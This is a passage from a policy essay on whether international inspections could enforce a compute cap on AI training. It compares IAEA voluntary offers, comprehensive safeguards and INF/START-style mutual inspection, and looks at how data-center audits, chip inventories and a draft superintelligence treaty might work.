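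Calling the offers "instrumental" therefore seems too strong. They probably removed one real objection from allies who had several, and made it awkward for them to keep refusing on grounds of fair competition. That was useful and required little of the United States and Britain. But pressure, fuel supplies and a change of government in Bonn also played a part.

### The same offer for data centers

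A compute cap could give data center operators much the same complaint that Japan's nuclear industry had in 1967. Suppose the cap required inspectors at every large data center in countries that do not lead in AI. An operator in Japan or the United Arab Emirates would have to admit them, spare staff to show them round and reassure customers about their data. If American and Chinese operators had no such duty, they could advertise that no foreign inspector would enter their buildings.

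The United States and China could each make a voluntary offer covering some of their largest data centers before a cap took effect. Inspectors would use the same methods there that they planned to use everywhere else. They might count the chips, check the equipment that monitors them, and record how long the work took and what it interrupted. Other countries would then have figures for the time and disruption involved, and inspectors would have made their early mistakes in countries that could easily cope with them.

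*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something fairly close to this. Its International AI Agency would develop in five phases, ending with trial audits of data centers. In the earlier phases, national institutes would test advanced models and share their methods, governments would agree on common standards, and the agency would begin to check compliance through documents and remote monitoring.

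The remote monitoring could use spot checks. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip and times the reply. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

On-site audits would make sure that nobody had interfered with this equipment. Belfield would limit them to the largest clusters and suggests that auditors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. This could keep the work small. If someone has tampered with a share $f$ of the racks, and auditors examine $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

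$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 5 per cent of the racks have been altered, auditors who examine 60 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered rack. That chance is nearly the same in a building with 1,000 racks as in one with 10,000. The calculation assumes that auditors can recognise tampering and that the operator has shown them all the racks. Even so, it suggests that a trial audit need not shut down a data center.

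Belfield's audits differ from a voluntary offer because they would check whether members of the agency were following its common standards, so every member would have much the same duty. In a voluntary offer, the AI leaders would accept inspections that nobody could demand of them, at sites they had listed. Belfield's plan would also attract members by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call this an unfair divide, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. An offer from the exporting countries to open their own data centers first would suit this plan, since it would show importers that the conditions were bearable.

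Timing is another difference. Belfield treats inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its inspection model. Johnson's offer also took thirteen years to become a working agreement. On that schedule, an offer made in 2026 would take effect in 2039, far too late for a cap meant to slow the systems now in development. Trial visits could start much sooner, because a government and a company can invite observers into a building without waiting for a treaty.

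Australia's compromise would be even more useful for AI than it was for nuclear power. American and British plants made up about half of the nuclear total, so inspecting them all would have doubled the budget. The United States and China may well have a larger share of the data centers that a cap would cover. If they had four times as many as all other countries combined, inspecting every one would multiply the inspectorate's budget by five. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and Belfield suggests that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of them.

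Australia's criteria also apply quite naturally to data centers. The newest and largest clusters would count as advanced designs, and a commercially sensitive site might be one that rents computing power to foreign customers. Operators have the most reason to fear for their secrets at these sites, so a successful visit to one would be the most persuasive.

China is the hardest part. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. A voluntary offer has the advantage that one country can make it alone. The United States and Britain did not wait for the Soviet Union, whose agreement took effect only in 1985. But the complaints of 1967 came from allies who were competing with American and British companies, so the Soviet absence did little to weaken the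 offers. In AI, Chinese companies are serious competitors, so if only the United States opened its data centers, American companies would have a commercial complaint of their own.

Johnson promised that inspections would begin only once the treaty's safeguards applied to other countries, which gave those countries a reason to agree. A government that opened its data centers unconditionally would gain experience sooner but would have less to bargain with. It is probably most practical to open two or three large sites for trials immediately and promise to open more once other countries accept inspections under a cap.

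## The case that the inspections are a token

In 2019 the United States had 273 facilities on the list it gives the IAEA. Inspectors visited one of them four times, for a total of 11 person-days. Japan, which has promised not to build nuclear weapons, hosted inspectors for 1,318 person-days that year. Critics of the voluntary offers argue that this gap makes the American inspections a token that lets a nuclear power claim to share a burden it hardly bears.

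West Germany, Italy and Japan had agreed that inspecting a sample of facilities would settle their complaint, but that complaint was mostly commercial. Many other non-nuclear-weapon states had little nuclear industry to protect. They objected more to the fact that five countries could keep and enlarge their arsenals, and inspecting American reactors did not change that.

### What the critics want

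The largest body of critics is the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. It speaks as a bloc at the Review Conference, where members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review how the treaty is working, normally every five years. Indonesia spoke for the group at the 2026 conference. In the movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the members call on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards, an older name for comprehensive safeguards. Libya then endorsed the statement on behalf of the Arab Group, according to UN Transcripts' *Main Committee II* (2026).

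The members had spelled out the demand a year earlier in a working paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025). Each nuclear-weapon state would conclude a new agreement with the IAEA solely to check whether that state was keeping its own promises under the treaty. One of those promises, in Article I, is not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them. Inspectors would also collect baseline data for measuring later disarmament. They would check that no more civil material went into weapons and that no nuclear help reached countries outside the treaty, a point on which the Arab Group has Israel in mind.

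*Verification* (2025), a companion paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, asks the five nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under full-scope safeguards and to declare all their weapons-grade material to the IAEA. Read literally, this includes the plants that make warheads, and it is hard to imagine any of them agreeing.

The more modest demand, to keep civil material out of weapons, would still change a great deal. The United States can currently withdraw material from inspection lawfully by sending a notice. Under the agreement that the non-aligned states want, moving civil plutonium into a warhead would be a breach that inspectors could look for.

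In its paper on safeguards, the group insists that nobody should turn voluntary undertakings into legal safeguards obligations. It presumably has the Additional Protocol in mind, which a non-nuclear-weapon state may decline. The group therefore wants voluntary measures to stay voluntary for its own members but become compulsory for the five nuclear-weapon states. Its members have some grounds for this distinction, since they have already given up nuclear weapons and accepted compulsory inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Still, a diplomat from one of the five could quote the passage against them.

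Other requests are milder. In 2010 the Review Conference, including all five nuclear-weapon states, adopted a 64-point action plan. Action 30 called for wider use of safeguards at peaceful facilities in those states, under the existing voluntary offers. But this was to be done in the most economic and practical way possible, within the IAEA's resources, and universal comprehensive safeguards were put off until all nuclear weapons were gone. If the IAEA was short of money, it could satisfy that wording without inspecting any more plants. Action 16 encouraged the five states to declare material their armed forces no longer needed and place it under international verification. The non-aligned states want to make both steps mandatory.

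The Vienna Group of Ten includes Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and several other American allies. Its paper *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) recommended that the conference call on all states to submit all relevant materials and activities to safeguards. That wording covers the nuclear-weapon states without singling them out.

The European Union's speech on safeguards at the 2026 conference urged countries to adopt comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols, but did not ask the five nuclear-weapon states to open more plants. The EU was speaking for Germany and Italy, which had led the complaints of 1967, but also for France, one of the five, which may explain the omission. The omission also fits the view that the old commercial grievance has largely faded, leaving the complaint to states that care more about disarmament.

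### The 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 NPT Review Conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last adopted a final document in 2010, so that year's action plan is still the latest text they have all accepted.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the dispute over Iran as the main cause of the conference's failure. Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states did not cause it. Members could not agree on a paragraph saying that Iran had failed to comply with the treaty and could never acquire nuclear weapons. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, then asked for agreement on improving the review process, and Russia, China and Iran blocked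 that as well.

The last of Viet's four drafts reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). It was considerably weaker on disarmament than the first. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the negotiators had removed or softened, including passages on halting the production of weapons material and on dismantling or converting the plants that make it. These measures were close to what the non-aligned states wanted inspectors to verify, so a successful conference would probably have given those states little. The next review conference is in 2031.

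Iran is a hard case for both sides. Inspectors spent 1,103 person-days there in 2019, more than in any country except Japan. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with the agency. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) describes how Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that same month, and how the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of it. A defender of the present system would say that inspectors should go where someone may be secretly building a bomb. A critic would point out that, of the two attackers, the United States hosts almost no inspectors and Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

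After the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their non-proliferation promises while the five neglected disarmament.

### What inspectors did in 2019

Evidence on this question is scarcer than it should be. The IAEA publishes the names of the facilities it has selected, but not the number of inspections it makes in the nuclear-weapon states, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). The best figures come from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The IAEA marked the full report for official use only and asked its Board to release just the opening statement and some background, but a copy later appeared on a specialist website.

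| State | Eligible facilities | Facilities under safeguards | Inspections | Person-days | Complementary access visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 273 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 43 | 200 | 0 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 23 | 110 | 0 |
| China | 26 | 3 | 8 | 67 | 0 |
| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **All five** | **400** | **11** | **79** | **392** | **0** |
| Japan | all compulsory | 125 | 279 | 1,318 | 24 |
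| Germany | all compulsory | 67 | 168 | 308 | 5 |

In the five nuclear-weapon states, safeguards apply only to the facilities the IAEA selects. It selected fewer than 3 per cent of those it could have chosen. Its inspectors worked about 6,665 person-days worldwide, and the five states accounted for 6 per cent of that total.

The United States received the same number of person-days of inspection as Poland, which has no nuclear power stations. Russia received four, the same as Albania, which has no nuclear facilities and only a small amount of material that inspectors check.

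The gap in the table would be even wider if the IAEA had not cut back its work in Japan and Germany. It has concluded that all nuclear material in those two countries is in peaceful use, which allows it to inspect their declared plants less intensively.

The year 2019 was typical. The IAEA reported that the number of facilities selected in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed roughly constant since 2015. Its field work there fluctuated around 750 calendar-days a year, a broader measure that includes travel and rest, and came to 711 in 2019. Governments had called in 2010 for wider use of the voluntary offers, but the call had no visible effect in those years.

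The IAEA made 149 complementary access visits worldwide in 2019. China and Russia could not have hosted any, because their protocols don't provide for them, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. Britain and France allow them within limits. The United States has the broadest terms and was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to host one. Its zero in the complementary access column therefore reflects the IAEA's choice of where to go, or its expectation that a visit would be of little use.

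More recent information is patchy. There were ten selected facilities in 2022, one fewer than in 2019. Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA again applied safeguards in all five states that year. The reported counts for 2024 are 37 inspections in Britain, down from 43 in 2019, and 10 visits in France, compared with 23 inspections in 2019. No public IAEA table confirms the 2024 counts, and the apparent fall in France could be partly a matter of definition, because a visit may not be the same as an inspection. Neither figure is evidence that the offers were growing.

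### How the American inspections shrank

Inspections under the American offer were once more substantial. For most of the 1980s, the IAEA moved its inspectors among power reactors and commercial fuel plants, which served the purpose President Johnson had announced. From 1983 to 1985, it also applied safeguards at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, a much more serious commitment than inspecting a power station.

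In 1993 the United States put the offer to a new use when President Clinton promised to open plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the weapons programme no longer needed, so that inspectors could check that it was not going back into warheads. This addressed the concerns of states that wanted disarmament, 17 years before all five nuclear-weapon states were asked to do the same under Action 16. But the government owned the material and kept it in government buildings, so inspecting it put no burden on American companies.

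That phase dwindled too. By the end of 2019 the IAEA had no highly enriched uranium under safeguards in any of the five states, and its only selected facility in the United States was a plutonium store. Governments can remove material even from a store like this. In its statement for 2022 the IAEA said that France, Russia and Britain had withdrawn nothing from their selected facilities, which implies that China and the United States had. A withdrawal may be innocent, because a government has to take material out to process or dispose of it, but inspectors cannot follow the material after it leaves.

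In 1981 the IAEA was inspecting about 1.5 per cent of the American list. By 2019 the share had fallen to

$$\frac{1}{273} \approx 0.4 \text{ per cent},$$

and no utility or fuel maker hosted routine inspections. As an answer to the complaint of 1967, the American offer had more or less stopped working. Hardly anyone seems to have protested on those grounds, perhaps because the Japanese and German companies had by then lived with inspectors for decades and knew that their secrets had survived.

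The decline resulted from the IAEA's choices. The United States kept its list long, and it has no veto over what the agency selects. The IAEA chose to inspect one storage site out of 273 facilities because its budget was tight and it had more urgent work in places such as Iran. Many of the governments that complain about the result also fund the agency. The inspections can fairly be called a token, but it would be unfair to say that the United States has kept inspectors out of its civil industry.

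### Where the inspectors' time goes

The IAEA's defenders can reply that counting facilities is misleading, because a few plants matter far more than the rest. A state could get weapons material most quickly from enrichment plants and plutonium stores, and inspectors spent 377 of their 392 person-days in the five states at these sites in 2019. They did not inspect any power reactors and made only two visits to them, to check design information.

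The IAEA's 2019 report breaks the effort down by state and by type of plant, but not by both together. It is possible to work out most of the rest. The facilities that the agency had selected in each state in 2022 match the totals for 2019, except for one research reactor, which must have been Chinese if the other states' selections had not changed. On that assumption, subtraction gives the following rough picture of 2019:

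| Selected facility | Inspections | Person-days |
|---|---:|---:|
| British enrichment plant | 22 | 126 |
| Two British stores | 21 | 74 |
| French enrichment plant | 21 | 97 |
| French reprocessing plant | 1 | 12 |
| French fuel plant | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese enrichment plant | 7 | 65 |
| Chinese research reactor | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese power reactor | 0 | 0 |
| American store | 4 | 11 |
| Russian store | 1 | 4 |

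The three enrichment plants averaged 96 person-days each. In the large group of non-nuclear-weapon states that the IAEA trusts most, which includes Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, enrichment plants averaged 69. So the owner of a British or French enrichment plant has probably dealt with inspectors more than many of its competitors have. (Iran's three plants averaged 207, but under exceptional monitoring.) Urenco, which owns the British plant, also enriches uranium in Germany and the Netherlands, so it would have had a reason to favour its British site if inspectors had stayed away from Britain.

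The plutonium figures, taken alone, make the case for the offers look stronger still. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium that is 8 kg. At the end of 2019 the agency had 12,077 significant quantities of unirradiated plutonium under safeguards outside reactor cores. About 90 per cent of this plutonium (10,941 significant quantities, or nearly 88 tonnes) was in the nuclear-weapon states.

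But a large stock of plutonium does not need much inspecting if it sits in a sealed store. The five held 16 per cent of all the material under safeguards, measured in significant quantities, and received 6 per cent of the inspection. The French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, is more worrying because it received only one inspection and 12 person-days. In 1979 the European Commission had expected the IAEA to spend 630 person-days a year at a British plant separating a single tonne of plutonium. The difference is very large, though some of it may be because the IAEA sometimes selects only part of a facility.

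The offers also produce a great deal of paperwork. In 2019 the five states supplied about 45 per cent of the inventory change reports, which record movements of nuclear material, that the IAEA received. Britain alone sent 243,158, nearly twice as many as Germany, because all its listed facilities have to report. This is a chore for British operators, but it also gives the IAEA figures to compare with those of countries that trade with Britain. Where inspectors never measure the material, however, the agency largely has to trust the operator's figures.

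Another reply to the critics is that more inspection of these five states would detect very little, since they may lawfully have nuclear weapons. It would also take inspectors away from countries where a missing kilogram of plutonium might reveal a forbidden bomb. If the IAEA moved 1,000 person-days from the rest of the world to American power reactors, the other countries would lose about 16 per cent of their inspections, and the world would probably be a little less safe.

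This is a good argument about how to use the present agreements, but it is partly circular as a defence of them. Inspections in the United States detect little because the agreement lets the government withdraw material from inspection for any purpose, and the non-aligned states want to change that rule. If they succeeded, a missing kilogram of civil plutonium in the United States would be evidence of a breach, as it is in Japan. The non-aligned states also want to verify how many warheads the United States has and whether it has helped another country to build one. Inspectors could not establish either at civil plants, so they would need access to military sites.

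Cost is a weaker excuse than it was when governments feared that full inspection of the American and British plants would double the safeguards budget. Suppose the IAEA inspected all 400 eligible facilities at the average German rate. It would need

$$400 \times \frac{308}{67} \approx 1{,}840 \text{ person-days},$$

which would increase its worldwide inspection effort by about 22 per cent. At the Japanese rate the increase would be 57 per cent. Both figures are probably too low for truly comprehensive safeguards. The French, Chinese and Russian lists leave out some civil plants, and the IAEA could hardly give the five the discount it gives to states where it has found all nuclear material to be in peaceful use.

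Inspecting a respectable sample would take far less effort. In the group that includes Japan and Germany, inspectors spent an average of about five person-days a year on each power reactor. At that rate, they could inspect 20 American reactors for around 100 person-days a year, or 1.5 per cent of their worldwide effort. The inspections would not catch any violators, but the United States would again share some of the burden, as it promised in 1967. The critics are right that saving money does not require the present number to be so low.

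### Which offers deserve the word

The inspections in Russia are plainly a token. The IAEA inspects one store once a year, which puts no meaningful burden on the Russian nuclear industry and checks very little of its material. Russia's protocol also rules out complementary access, so nothing else in the arrangement makes up for how little the inspections cover.

The United States is a more complicated case because it offers a long list of facilities but receives little inspection. In 2019, inspectors spent 11 person-days there, less than 1 per cent of the about 1,250 they would have spent if they had covered the American list at the German rate. A foreign competitor would rightly call this a token. But the long list still has some value, since the IAEA could pick a commercial reactor or fuel plant from it next year without negotiating a new agreement.

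Inspections of data centers could easily become a token too. The United States might offer hundreds of sites, and a small inspectorate with more suspicious places to visit might choose only one. If governments want the burden of inspection to stay visible, they could write a minimum number of inspections into the agreement and settle who pays for them. They would be wise to do this at the start, while other countries are still watching.

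Calling the inspections a token is about half right for China. Nearly all the effort there went to a single enrichment plant, and 65 person-days is substantial for one plant. The IAEA hardly inspected anything else China offered. In 2019 it did not inspect a power reactor it had selected, though it did check design information.

The IAEA selected 3 of the 17 facilities on France's list, by far the highest share among the five nuclear-weapon states, and spent more person-days in France than in Spain or Sweden. That share overstates how much of France's civil industry is open to the IAEA, because the list is short. France has more than 50 power reactors, so most of the industry cannot be on it. French officials answer that Euratom inspects every site with civil material, which is true and makes the burden on French companies heavier than the IAEA's figures suggest. France's offer is probably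 better described as narrow than as token, although 12 person-days at a reprocessing plant is close to token.

The inspections in Britain are more than a token. Inspectors spent 200 person-days there, more than in Belgium or the Netherlands and about two-thirds of the German figure. That averages 3.3 person-days for each of the 61 facilities on the British list, compared with 4.6 in Germany. British industry as a whole carries a roughly normal load, though a German company could still complain that the burden falls on three facilities and spares the other 58.

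Even so, the British record would not satisfy the non-aligned states, because Britain can withdraw material from inspection for national security reasons and the inspections put no limit on its arsenal. Those states would still object if inspectors spent 2,000 person-days there. Similarly, a country that cannot get enough AI compute may not care how often inspectors visit another country's data centers.

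## The case for binding inspection of any state under a cap

The IAEA spent only 11 person-days in the United States in 2019. This did not weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on new nuclear powers, because the United States may keep its weapons and inspectors there had no forbidden bomb programme to miss. But the AI leaders could break a compute cap that bound them, and they probably own most of the chips needed to do so. This is the main reason to think the voluntary offer is the wrong nuclear precedent. A cap could instead copy the compulsory safeguards in countries like Japan and Brazil, or Washington and Moscow's inspections of each other's missiles.

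### Equal burden and detection

President Johnson's offer was meant to show that American companies would put up with the same inspections as Japanese ones. The inspections would have shown this even if an inspector had failed to notice that a kilogram of uranium was missing.

Detecting a breach requires much more than inspecting the sites a state volunteers. Suppose the United States listed five data centers under a voluntary offer, and a company then trained a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP at a sixth that was not listed. The training run would use ten times the compute allowed under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP without breaking the inspection agreement, and inspectors at the five listed sites would correctly report that they had found nothing wrong.

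The United States could also evade inspection at listed sites if it kept the right it has under its IAEA agreement to remove a facility from the list by sending a notice. It could take a data center with 10,000 chips off the list, spend three days on a forbidden training run and then put it back.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects voluntary submission of chips for much the same reason. It predicts that some owners would refuse, and that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. That suspicion could cause a cap to fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

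Satellites and other monitoring from outside are less useful for checking limits on AI than for checking limits on missiles. A defender of the voluntary offer could point to 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles without any inspections and relied on such monitoring to catch cheats. A satellite can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires the cooperation of the state under inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that spying and satellites are of limited use for checking rules about computation.

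### Comprehensive safeguards for the leaders

The United States and China could instead accept the kind of safeguards agreement that Japan has. Japan must declare all its nuclear material, so an undeclared store would be a breach, whereas a state with a voluntary offer can legally leave a store off its list.

Refusal has consequences too. As Baker explains, the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council because it cannot verify that the state is complying, without proving that anyone took material for a bomb. It has reported a state for refusing a special investigation, although it tends to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

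Comprehensive safeguards have worked well at declared plants. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a plant under these safeguards. The known failures, such as the one in Iraq, involved secret facilities.

An AI version would need much more frequent checks. The IAEA usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing the $10^{15}$ operations a second assumed earlier and busy 40 per cent of the time, could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven hours. Monthly visits would catch such a run only if the site kept reliable records between visits, so inspectors would need to leave equipment there.

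Comprehensive safeguards also depend on someone being able to act on an inspector's report, and the United States and China could each veto any response by the Security Council.

### Inspection between rivals

The missile treaties operated without a higher authority. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START of 2010 limited long-range weapons. Each side had to tell the other the number, type and location of every weapon covered. The other side's inspectors then checked this information, mostly by counting and measuring missiles. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

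Detailed declarations make lying riskier. If Russia had declared only its total number of missiles, the United States would have had to find most of them to prove the figure wrong. Baker notes that because Russia had to give a number for each base, a visit to one base could expose a false declaration. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and each side used satellites to look for secret ones. The treaties banned interference with this monitoring.

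The INF Treaty also allowed each side to monitor one of the other's factories permanently. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could measure or X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not go inside the factory. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

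The three arrangements differ as follows:

| | What the state declares | Who chooses the sites | What happens after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | Facilities it is willing to open | The IAEA, from the state's list | The state can usually end inspection lawfully by removing the facility |
| Comprehensive safeguards | All its peaceful nuclear material | The IAEA, among all declared facilities | The IAEA can report the state to the Security Council |
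| INF and START | Every weapon the treaty limits, with its location | The rival, among declared sites, up to a yearly quota | The rival can stop cooperating or leave the treaty |

The last remedy, leaving or suspending the treaty, is crude. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine. Detection was also slow. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. But by then the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under that treaty, and for years the American government certified that Russia was complying with New START.

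Mutual inspection has an advantage over the IAEA's work in the United States because a rival that fears losing a race would probably use every inspection in its quota.

The drawback of having two rivals inspect each other is that other countries have to trust them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. A cap that covered only the United States and China could follow the INF model. A worldwide cap would need an inspectorate as well, partly because Brazil or Nigeria could not easily check what American inspectors reported about China.

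### What inspectors would do at a data center

Baker has worked out how inspectors might keep track of AI chips using methods that states have already accepted for nuclear material and missiles. The operator would declare every chip in the building, with its type, location and serial number. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips, to check whether any have been removed. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and compare the serial numbers on some of them with the declaration, to check whether the operator has brought in undeclared ones.

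Inspectors can check compliance with a cap using today's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they allowed physical access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility, but the obstacle is political, since no international body can compel companies to submit them. A treaty with binding inspection would create such a body.

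A correct serial number does not prove that a chip is unaltered, so inspectors would also want to open a random sample and look for tampering. That is harder than checking serial numbers. Today's chips have few features designed to show a foreign government that nobody has modified them.

Next, inspectors would compare the building with its declared plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, during and after construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, inspectors would look for undeclared server rooms and check that areas declared as storage were used for storage. Some would stand at the exits during a visit, in case staff tried to wheel racks out of a room before other inspectors reached it. Inspectors could do all of this with existing technology.

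Cameras could then watch the doors and racks between visits. Seals are useful mainly for unused equipment, since an intact seal on a switched-off rack means the rack has probably stayed off. A camera can't show whether a working rack is training a model or running one, because the lights blink the same way in both cases.

Limiting the cables between chips would help with this. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips answering customers' questions in text send little data out of the group, but chips training a large model have to exchange a great deal. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and engineers could probably build the system by adapting existing equipment. The limit would still leave a gap, because on the round figures above, one group could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP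 by itself in about seven and a half months.

The most demanding step is to check the records of what the chips did. The operator keeps a register of every job. A verifier runs parts of some jobs again to see whether the results match, and then works out whether the chips had enough time left over for a forbidden run:

$$\text{unexplained operations} = \text{operations the chips could have done} - \text{operations in verified jobs}$$

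This resembles the IAEA's calculation of material unaccounted for. In 30 days, 10,000 of the chips described earlier could do about $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit. To rule out a forbidden run that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the work, or more than 99 per cent with 100,000 chips.

Small errors matter a lot at that scale. If the chips at the smaller site were busy 50 per cent of the time and the operator persuaded inspectors that the figure was 40, the operator could hide $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a month, enough for two forbidden runs. Nuclear accountants have a similar problem with large plants. At a plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 10 kg, more than the IAEA estimates a bomb needs.

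Scher and Thiergart regard this kind of check as difficult. The verifier needs a company's code and data to rerun its jobs, so both countries would have to trust that the computers used for the reruns would not leak them. No shared facility for doing this exists. The measurements also need work. Baker and colleagues list estimating how busy a chip was from its power use as one of the open problems.

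Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own:

- security features inside the chips, which would log what they did
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signs, combined with partial reruns
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

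Governments could start on the last three layers with relatively little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues similarly classify rules about data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs simple monitoring hardware in each data center and a separate data center, checked by both countries, that can analyse the results without revealing secrets. Their assessment already allows for two developments that would make verification harder, since they assumed that developers would learn to spread training across many small sites and that armies would use AI for secret work.

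On this evidence, inspectors could fairly soon check a cap on the number of chips a state holds, but checking a cap on training runs would take longer. Keeping inspectors in the data centers could make up for some of the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A treaty could also require owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, which would work today but would be very expensive.

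A shortage of qualified staff could also limit inspections. Checking serial numbers requires care more than specialist knowledge, but reviewing a training run requires people who understand how companies train models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

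### A draft treaty with Washington and Beijing in charge

People have been drafting compute treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed text so far is the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an example of a possible agreement. A companion version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

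The draft bans new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under the draft, their owners could keep running them but could not improve them much.

The draft applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are leading data-center chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. Within 120 days, every member would have to move all groups above this threshold into declared facilities and give a technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Members would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors had supervised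 its destruction.

These duties bind the United States and China as much as they bind any other member. A company planning a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An American company therefore could not start a run of this size in Texas without a Chinese inspector's approval.

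The two countries also get powers no other country has. At first they would be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and they would decide by consensus. Either can veto the technical body's decisions, and that body must share everything it learns with both. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts the strongest states from its main obligation, this draft binds them and lets them run the system. A Brazilian official might still object to the agreement, but could not say that it exempts American data centers from inspection.

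The weakest part is the treatment of suspected secret sites. Any member may request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own suspected sites, which largely recreates the Security Council problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

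The draft relies on other pressures instead. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence on violations. A member with credible evidence of forbidden work could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the equipment. Such threats might deter a small country, but it seems unlikely that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centers to enforce a treaty.

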